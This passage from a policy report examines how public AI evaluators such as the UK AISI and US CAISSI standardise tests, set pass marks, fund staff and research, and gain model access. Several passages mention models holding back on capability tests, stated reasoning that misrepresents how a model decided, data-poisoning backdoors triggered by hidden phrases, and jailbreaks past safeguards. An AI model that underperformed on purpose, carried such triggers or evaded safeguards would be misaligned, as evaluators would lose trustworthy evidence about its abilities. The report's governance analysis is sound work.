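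Even the write-up is inconsistent about which model did worse when testers raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random. It is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the list of key findings.

Members also contributed unequally to the exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classified what each member did and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of either Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the third, and the paper found no later published exercise.

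### Written procedures from NIST and the network

The main American guidance on test procedure is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 as a voluntary first draft, open for comment until the end of March. The draft goes through, in order, deciding what to measure, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

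The international network was still citing that draft when it published its own first guide in July. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, and is for private evaluators who run existing tests. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but decide whether to use identical prompts based on the purpose of the test. Following this advice would have made the three teams in the pilot state their purpose before they started, though it would not have removed the gap in the reading test.

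The guide suggests, as a starting point, tuning prompts on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final test. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the reported score would then be based on 20 to 30 answers, and its error bars would be very wide. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage.

Its record-keeping rules are easier to apply. Evaluators should record the model's version, the settings, the exact code, and whether safeguards were on. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because its performance can differ between providers.

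The network's guide does not cover agent evaluations, red-teaming, uplift studies or tests of how models tend to behave. Public evaluators used these methods to produce most of their important findings, including the results from AISI's cyber ranges, the GPT-5 jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

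NIST has begun to fill another of these gaps. In November 2026 it published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, covers much more than testing because it advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a second public draft, which was open for comment until March 2025.

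NIST is also working on a method that could make tests less alike. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes a four-stage process that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own needs. A hospital and a bank probably should test different things, but if each builds its own test, neither can say much about whose system is safer.

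The guidance is voluntary and evaluators don't have to declare whether they used it, so it is hard to say how many follow any of it.

### Europe's code and the formal standards bodies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. It is voluntary too, but signatories can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission can now enforce. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

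The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most powerful models. As NAAIMES notes, it requires evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means the score reflects the ability being tested rather than, say, leaked answers or a broken tool. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else could repeat the test and get much the same result. Under the code, companies should also make a serious effort at elicitation and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

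These are good requirements, but they describe what an evaluation must achieve and let the company decide how. Two companies could comply while using different tasks, tools and budgets, and nobody could compare their results.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This work has run well behind schedule, and most of it concerns "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. The standards will not provide a method for testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon.

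The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have made the most progress on how organisations manage their AI work. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers tasks such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. A company can get a certificate for meeting the standard, but the certificate shows only that it has the right procedures. Its model could still fail against a simple jailbreak. ISO and IEC are also developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119.

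### What should a company have to report?

In the 2024 pilot, the institutes could explain the gap in their maths scores only because they had shared code and logs. Readers of a company's safety report usually have far less information, which is why the two published rates for GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks are hard to reconcile.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It gives developers a checklist of what to disclose, including how they elicited the model's performance. One argument for it is that developers often write these reports in a hurry before a release, and a clear list reduces mistakes.

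Full disclosure could help an attacker, so the standard lets developers leave out sensitive details, but they should give those details to an independent third party, such as a public evaluator, and include a statement from that party in the report. This would be a useful job for a body like AISI, which can read dangerous material that the public can't. The Canadian institute similarly advises evaluators to be open about a test's purpose and method but to withhold hazardous questions and the details of jailbreaks.

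A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with the checklist. Those reports predate the standard, so the comparison gives a baseline but can't show whether companies have since adopted the standard.

### Pass marks

A pass mark ties a decision to a test result. For example, a rule might bar a company from releasing a model that completes more than a certain share of tasks. For most dangerous abilities, only the companies' own policies set pass marks. OpenAI defines "Critical" cyber ability in its own framework, and other developers use different definitions. The EU code requires companies to define risk levels in advance and decide which are acceptable, but it leaves the choice of levels to them.

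In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee said that a chatbot service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The Chinese authorities could set these thresholds because they had already decided what a chatbot must not say. Governments that disagree on what a chatbot must not say could not share these thresholds, even if they measured refusals in the same way.

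With a pass mark, small differences in method can also decide whether a model passes. If a regulator had required a score of 80 on the pilot's reading test, Llama would have passed the American version and failed the British and Singaporean ones. In tests for dangerous abilities, a model passes by scoring low, so a company could pass by trying less hard to bring out what its model can do.

In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a benchmark that the AI company Scale produced to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. New benchmarks like this keep appearing, but someone still has to decide how high a score is too high, and that depends partly on how much risk the public will accept.

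### Who is competent to test?

Accreditation means an authority formally recognises a testing body as competent. It is routine in other fields. The international standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, that its staff can carry them out, and that it knows how uncertain its results are. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or the NVLAP programme at NIST, sends assessors to check this. It also expects the laboratory to take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results.

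The network's pilot was in effect an informal proficiency test, and three government institutes at first disagreed about how good a model was at school maths. This suggests that regular proficiency tests for AI evaluators would be useful, and that many private evaluators would find them difficult.

Accreditation normally covers particular tests, so a laboratory that has shown it can measure lead in drinking water must show separately that it can count bacteria. For AI, assessors could already check an evaluator's record-keeping and its handling of simple benchmarks. They would struggle to judge its work on agents or jailbreaks, because the field has no settled method to compare it with. An early scheme might therefore accredit evaluators for simple benchmarks but not for the more important tests of agents and jailbreaks.

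A competent evaluator also needs enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of findings. Adan and colleagues describe a standard, AEF-1, that sets these as minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. They looked at eight evaluations involving African evaluators and found none that documented meeting every condition. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. METR's investigation of OpenAI might also fall short on freedom of scope and presentation, because the questions were agreed with the company and the company made redactions.

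ISO and IEC have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify how companies manage AI. It covers auditing a company's procedures, not testing its models.

### The case against standardising now

Some people think it is too early to standardise most of this, and the third joint exercise supports their view. Its cyber testers doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million and got almost no extra successes. On that evidence, a committee could reasonably have set a standard limit of 2.5 million. AISI's later tests with 50 million tokens showed that this limit would have made the most capable models look far less dangerous than they were. Seah and colleagues did warn that their result might not hold for better models, but a standard based on a finding can easily leave out such a warning.

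Formal standards bodies are poorly suited to a field that changes this fast. A new ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, and ISO then reviews it at least every five years. By the first review, auditors will have trained staff in the standard's method and companies will have built procedures around it, so both will have reasons to resist a better one.

A standard test also gives developers something to train for, which they can do without cheating. If a company must pass a benchmark to sell its model, it will train the model on similar questions until the score improves, whether or not the model becomes safer in other situations.

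Standards also conflict with secrecy. People normally expect to be able to read a standard and check whether someone has followed it, but publishing the full set of questions from a weapons test would help attackers.

Supporters of standards can reasonably answer the complaint that standards go out of date by starting with reporting rules and leaving pass marks until later. A rule that evaluators must state how many tokens they used, and how the score changed with the budget, would have remained useful throughout, whereas a required budget of 2.5 million tokens goes out of date quickly. The reporting rule would also have helped readers notice when the old limit had become too low.

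Review dates would help with lock-in. A procedure could expire after a year unless its authors renewed it, and evaluators could number each version, as the network's guide recommends for test code. But if procedures change often, scores from different versions may not be comparable. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions on the same few models, but this takes more time.

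Evaluators can make it harder to train models for a test by publishing its design and some sample questions but keeping the rest private. NIST is trying this with its AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports that the programme grades models on data that only NIST provides. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

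A serious drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. OpenAI could read the problems and tests in SWE-bench Verified, so it was able to show that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A secret benchmark could have as many faults, and they could go uncorrected for years. The evaluator should at least let a second evaluator inspect the hidden questions, preferably one that had no part in writing them.

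These replies make a strong case for standard reporting now and a much weaker one for common pass marks. The sceptics are right that a bad standard can do harm, but without a standard each company chooses its own method, and it may also settle on a poor one and keep it.

### Competing standards and mutual recognition

A developer that sells its models worldwide could soon face a European code backed by law, voluntary American guidance, and Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say. Terminology is also diverging, as NIST now writes of "SI-driven uplift" where other institutes would say "AI". China produces many of the best open models but does not belong to the international network, so an agreement among the network's ten members would not include it.

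One way to avoid retesting every model in every country is mutual recognition, where one government accepts results from testing bodies in another. The EU and the United States have done this for telecoms equipment since the late 1990s, with laboratories on one side testing products against the other side's rules. For AI, the European Commission might accept AISI's measurements of a model's cyber ability but set its own limit on how much ability is acceptable. Governments would need to agree on the test procedure and trust one another's testers.

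Mutual recognition of evaluation results would save scarce experts a great deal of work in the days before a release, when companies and evaluators have the least time. But a developer could then take its model to the most lenient recognised evaluator and use that result everywhere.

Full recognition would also remove a useful check. Singapore's low maths score for Llama in 2024 was noticed because two other institutes had run the same test. If they had accepted Singapore's result instead, all three would have believed that Llama scored 89.9%. Governments that recognise one another's evaluations should therefore still repeat some of them, especially when a low score is the main reason for treating a model as safe.

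## What does a public evaluator cost, and what research does the money pay for?

Repeating another country's tests takes money and skilled people. In November 2026 ABC News reported that the US evaluator, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

### The British and American budgets

Official British figures support that ratio. DSIT, the science department that founded AISI, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). At the exchange rate used in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026), £60 million is about $80 million. AISI's website still advertises £66 million a year, but the department's lower figure is the better guide to 2026/27.

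The four later years add up to £240 million, the sum that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT described this as enough to "maintain current operations", but with inflation at 2%, a flat budget of £60 million would buy in 2029/30 what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI without saying how many years it would cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year, more than 13 times what CAISSI gets now. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government is also spending £40 million on a separate National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit will probably try to hire many of the same people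 as AISI.

Congress set a maximum for the American centre's 2026 budget but no minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording, which gives NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million and the centre "up to" $10 million. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

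The Trump administration has asked for more money for 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) puts the request at $27 million and says the increase would also support 34 new AI posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of routine adjustments. Of the new money, $5 million is partly for publishing evaluations of frontier models, which the centre had stopped doing by November. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although about two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects chosen by Congress.

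Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

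Few other governments publish comparable figures. The sums below for Canada, Australia and Singapore are those their governments announced when they set up the bodies, and may be out of date.

| Body | Announced money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million | Testing, research and grants; no period given for the extra sum |
| US: CAISSI | Up to $10 million in 2026 | The centre only; the administration requested $27–28 million for 2027 |
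| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research, partly through outside grants |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Setting up the institute |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Trust technologies in general; the money predates the centre's AI safety role |

These totals leave out help from the rest of government. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the United States may have more capacity to test AI than the centre's budget pays for. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and their agencies can take them back.

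### Staff cost more than test runs

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). A budget of £60 million is at most £600,000 for each of them, and it also has to cover policy and support staff, computing, contractors and grants. CAISSI has far less money. If an expert costs $300,000 a year including support, $10 million would pay for 33 experts and leave nothing for computing.

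Running a test can be cheap. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in total. Building the range cost far more, and AISI now has to pay for a harder one. If five engineers worked full time for the five months it took to build the Zero Energy range, at £150,000 a year each including overheads, their time alone would have cost more than £300,000.

Experiments that involve training models need much more computing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, an advantage that doesn't appear in its budget. Other researchers use the same machines, so the £1.5 billion can't be counted as AISI's own funding. The House Science Committee's account of the American request mentions new posts but gives no sum for computing.

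Both evaluators have far smaller budgets than the companies they test. Collins reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. AISI's £60 million is less than 1% of that, and CAISI's $10 million is less than 0.1%. An evaluator needs much less money than a developer because it doesn't have to build frontier models, but it does have to compete with developers for staff.

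### How AISI hires specialists

The British civil service normally has to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which can take months. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can by law approve exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

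In 2024 AISI asked the commission for help. The two bodies tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role without seeking permission for each one. In return, AISI had to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the approvals. The commission later let AISI hire more people this way and offered the approach to other organisations. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, but its account of the scheme gives no figures for how many people AISI hired or how long they stayed. Both bodies also have an interest in calling the scheme a success.

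The AI Security Institute (AISI) also gets around ordinary civil service pay by giving technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary. It advertised one research job as outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists. In 2025 AISI advertised its most senior technical grade at £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary and the rest was allowance. It adds a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. At that grade, the contribution would be just under £20,000, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the whole package.

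Cavanaugh and Camilleri say this is still less than the private sector pays, but that AISI has attracted top technical people anyway. AISI offers them access to several companies' models before release, the chance to publish, and freedom to do research that doesn't have to improve a product. If the companies stopped sharing unreleased models, AISI could lose recruits as well as the chance to test those models.

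AISI can sponsor visas and hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, which gives it a much larger pool of candidates. But standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level requires ten or more. A researcher who has just moved from California could start work on coding agents but might wait a decade to see the most secret intelligence on weapons. This weakens one of the best arguments for a public evaluator, its access to government intelligence on threats, because the people who know most about AI may not be allowed to see it.

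### The cost of losing them

Experts who could earn more elsewhere may not stay long. AISI's careers page quotes praise from a former chief scientist and a former research director. Its director has also changed recently. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director only a few months after joining, and AISI's website now lists Henry de Zoete as director. The American centre has also lost staff and has no permanent leader.

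AISI does not publish figures on what it loses to turnover, but a rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. If 25 of 100 technical staff left each year, each job stayed empty for three months, and each replacement worked at half speed for the next three, AISI would lose 4.5 months of work per departure, or about nine person-years annually. If 50 people left each year, it would lose almost 19 person-years, nearly a fifth of its technical capacity. These estimates leave out what departing staff knew about particular models and the time colleagues spend interviewing and training their successors.

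Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seems to accept high turnover. FedScoop reported that he told Congress the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and that this takes money. Short stints bring in people with recent experience of how companies build models. But they suit a single test better than a multi-year research programme, and someone who plans to return to a developer may be reluctant to annoy it.

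### Research that companies are less likely to fund

Public evaluators spend some of their money on research that is not tied to a particular model release. Beaumont lists two examples from 2025. One was an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. It found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The other was a study with Anthropic of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data. About 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in every model tested, regardless of size.

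Companies underinvest in published test methods because their rivals can use them for free, but they have more reason to fund some other safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so companies already pay for a lot of that work. Public money is most useful for research they have less reason to fund, such as studies that would worry their own customers, independent attempts to repeat a rival's results, and work on dangers that products do not yet pose.

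Companies sometimes support research that helps everyone, as Anthropic did with the poisoning study, so a government could end up paying for work that a company would have done anyway. Companies also have better models and more computing power than most universities, so an academic with a grant may spend two years on a problem in a model that nobody uses any more. Public funding can still be worthwhile, but these are reasons to ask applicants why a company wouldn't do the work and how they will get access to current models.

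### Grants to outside researchers

AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund that gives up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund would support work on misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, and society's resilience to new threats.

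AISI's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Canada's institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached £27 million and AISI announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries.

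Beaumont reports that AISI's programmes attracted "thousands of proposals". That shows that many researchers want the money, but not that their work will make AI safer. Most of the Alignment Project's research is too recent to judge. A useful test in a few years would be whether AISI or a developer has changed how it tests or trains models because of something a grant-holder found.

Other governments have funded research in different ways. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, set up a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. Canada's institute supports academic projects through CIFAR, a research organisation. The EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for help with assessing risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. A contract lets the office choose the questions and set a deadline for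 the answers, which suits a regulator. Grants give researchers more room to pursue ideas that the office hasn't thought of.

### Should AISI's experts be choosing grants?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They argue that AISI should concentrate on work where it adds unique value and should not become a research funder. AISI already funds research, so the practical question is whether it should fund more or less.

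The case for AISI spending less on grants is strongest just before a major release, when it may have only days to test a model. Few other organisations could do that test, but several in Britain can award grants. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, has more than £9 billion to spend in 2026/27. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs riskier projects, has £220 million, nearly four times AISI's planned budget.

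Beaumont takes the opposite view of AISI's role, arguing that one organisation cannot solve AI security alone. A hundred specialists can't cover every risk, and outside researchers may try methods that AISI's own staff would reject. Grants also train people AISI might later hire. And AISI knows which problems delay real tests, while a general research funder might not.

The disagreement looks smaller once we estimate the time involved. If AISI received 2,000 proposals and two experts each spent an hour on every one, reading them would take 4,000 hours, or about two and a half person-years. That would be noticeable but manageable for a team of 100. Advising grant-holders and checking their progress could take much longer. AISI could avoid most of this work by choosing the research problems and judging a shortlist while another funder handled the applications, contracts and payments.

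Cavanaugh and Camilleri's own plan would also take up staff time. They want AISI to help private assurance firms become trusted providers, and to lend technical teams to large research projects with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If protecting specialists' time is the priority, this work should have to meet the same standard as grant-making.

### When AI companies help pay

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. This is less worrying than if OpenAI paid AISI to test its models, because the money goes to outside researchers and AISI's testers don't depend on it. But it could still affect which research gets done. A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid a project that would embarrass a donor, and a funder may prefer topics its donors find useful, even if no donor asks it to.

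OpenAI said its money would support projects that had already been through the existing selection process, and would not influence that process. This is a sensible safeguard, but it covers only the choice of projects in that round. AISI could also keep donors off selection panels, publish how much each gives, and guarantee that grant-holders can publish without a donor's approval. It could take several years' money in advance, so that a company could not stop paying after a bad result.

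Gifts of computing or model access need particular care. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. At face value, that is twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the lab, but the credits probably cost the companies less, and the lab can spend them only on the donors' models. If its staff build their tools around those models, changing supplier later will be expensive, and the lab may find it awkward to criticise its suppliers.

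A compulsory levy would let companies pay without giving them this kind of influence, because no single company could withdraw its money over an unwelcome finding. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its money mainly from fees on the firms it regulates. Parliament could fund AISI in a similar way, with fees based on a developer's size, though the industry might still lobby to keep the levy low.

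## What access does a public evaluator need, and who can refuse it?

Even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. The developer can also share it on terms that make the test much less useful, such as leaving every filter on or allowing only three days for testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it, and time as three separate things an evaluator needs.

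### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a company claims that its new model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account asks for help, and the model refuses. This shows that the public product refused those requests, but the model may still be able to help without its safeguards. Usage limits may also leave the evaluator with too few answers for a reliable estimate, and the company might close the account because the requests look suspicious.

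The evaluator learns more about the model's ability if the developer removes the safeguards. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A high score then shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A low score is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. The evaluator also needs access to the public version to test the safeguards.

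Records of the model's reasoning can help explain a low score, since they may show whether the model tried and got the biology wrong or decided not to try. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that the reasons language models give for their decisions often don't match how they made those decisions. A record that looks honest is therefore only moderate evidence that the model did its best.

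Fine-tuning provides a tougher test. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If the model still can't plan the virus work after such training, the evaluator has much better evidence that it lacks the ability. But too much training could teach the model something new, and the test would then overstate the danger of the original model.

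Developers can also let evaluators see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which saves much testing when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once. If the model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator who sees the probabilities can find the 0.1% with a single query.

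Internal documents and conversations with staff let the evaluator check the company's claims as well as its model. Records of the training data may show that material on viruses got past the company's filters, and internal test results may be worse than the published ones. Without such documents, the evaluator has to rely on the company's assurances. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was useful, but METR had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

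The deepest access is to the model's weights and the internal activity they produce. With it, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt will make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. It can also look for evidence that questioning the model can't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. Thousands of balanced answers can't rule this out. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers. Researchers are still developing methods for reading this activity, so a negative result could mean that the methods missed something.

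Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with this deepest level of access. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their weights, so British and American evaluators can examine those Chinese models more thoroughly than the leading American ones.

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
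|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions with safeguards on or off; reasoning records | Topics in the training data; how the safeguards work; brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed test methods and settings | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also internal activity and direct tests of the filters | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | Models whose release depends on the results |

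### Why a few days can't support a broad claim

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in all three of their access levels. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little time to meet even the lowest level.

A short test can still prove that a danger exists, because one working jailbreak is enough. But the strength of a claim that a model is safe depends on how hard the evaluator searched. If a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness on each day of testing, the chance that it has missed the weakness is 73% (0.9³) after three days and about 12% after 20. So a team that finds no way past the safeguards in three days can't conclude that there is no practical way past them.

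Short access periods are a bigger problem for modern tests of agents because a single attempt can take days. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours. An evaluator with three days could run many copies at once, but if a faulty tool spoiled them all, it would not have time to run them all again. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests.

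More access can't fully make up for lost time. A thousand pages of internal documents are of little use to a team that has no time to read them, and fine-tuning adds work. Word probabilities are an exception because they let the evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer questions.

Longer tests have drawbacks too. The developer has to assign staff to support them and may have to delay the release. If it keeps changing the model during testing, the results may describe a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise would be to start early on a near-final version and save a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

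### Is questioning a model enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets an auditor send a model questions and read its answers, isn't enough for a rigorous audit, even with the model's safeguards off.

Their main reason is that there are too many possible questions to try. Someone may have planted a hidden weakness that appears only when a user types a certain phrase. If the phrase has five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about three million years. Evaluators therefore have to guess which questions matter, and can miss failures their guesses don't cover. A developer that knows the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

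Black-box access also makes it hard to find the cause of a result. A refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked the model's answer, and anyone who wants to repair or defeat the safeguards needs to know which.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing, calling it the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also works on any model, whatever its internal design. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also consider black-box testing useful, and this paper leaves open when auditors need more access.

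Tests that use a closed model's weights can be realistic even though criminals don't have those weights. Casper and colleagues note that researchers designed some of the most effective attacks on closed models using an open model, then found that they also worked on the closed one. Thieves might also obtain the weights. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

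Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access for evaluators. Their technical argument is still strong when an evaluator claims that a model *can't* do something, but it matters less when the evaluator only wants to show that the public product fails in some obvious way. Developers have also become more open since 2024, at least with government bodies. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American evaluators several versions of their filters, with details of known vulnerabilities.

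### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to grant access. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's internal design, which a rival would like to know. An evaluator that works with several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

Misuse is a more serious worry for the public. A version of a model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyber attack, and a leaked list of flaws in the filters could help anyone do the same. AISI also can't assume that companies will trust its security after its tests of Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

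A developer can give an evaluator deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator run approved analyses remotely, or invite the evaluator to a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues compare on-site visits to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Companies can also use accounts that expire automatically, keep records of what each evaluator opens, and appoint one employee to handle requests. Casper and colleagues say employees may be a bigger risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

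Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could offer AL2 today without much risk. That seems reasonable when the evaluator is a public body with security-cleared staff, but less so when it is a small start-up. Their case for AL3 is weaker, because the tools for analysing a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow or awkward for routine use on the largest models. None of these measures removes the harm a delay does to a company, which is greatest when a rival is about to release a similar model.

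### The American agreements

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the American centre, then called CAISI, in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records how two parties intend to work together and usually can't be enforced in court.

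Announcements of the deals don't fully explain what access the centre will have. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre would test the models in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST's announcement gave no minimum testing period and did not mention fine-tuning or access to weights.

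In practice, an American company may find it hard to refuse its own government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew access to both models. About two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

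President Trump had signed an executive order that month promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quoted OpenAI executives as saying the process did not yet exist, and suggested that cooperation did not seem very voluntary in the meantime. In August the administration was finalising a security review that would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear how the White House would enforce it.

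A similar dispute concerns who may use new models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their early-access partners. The White House said participation was voluntary. If the report is right, the US government can decide whether foreign bodies see an American model before release, even though its own evaluator has no legal right to test one.

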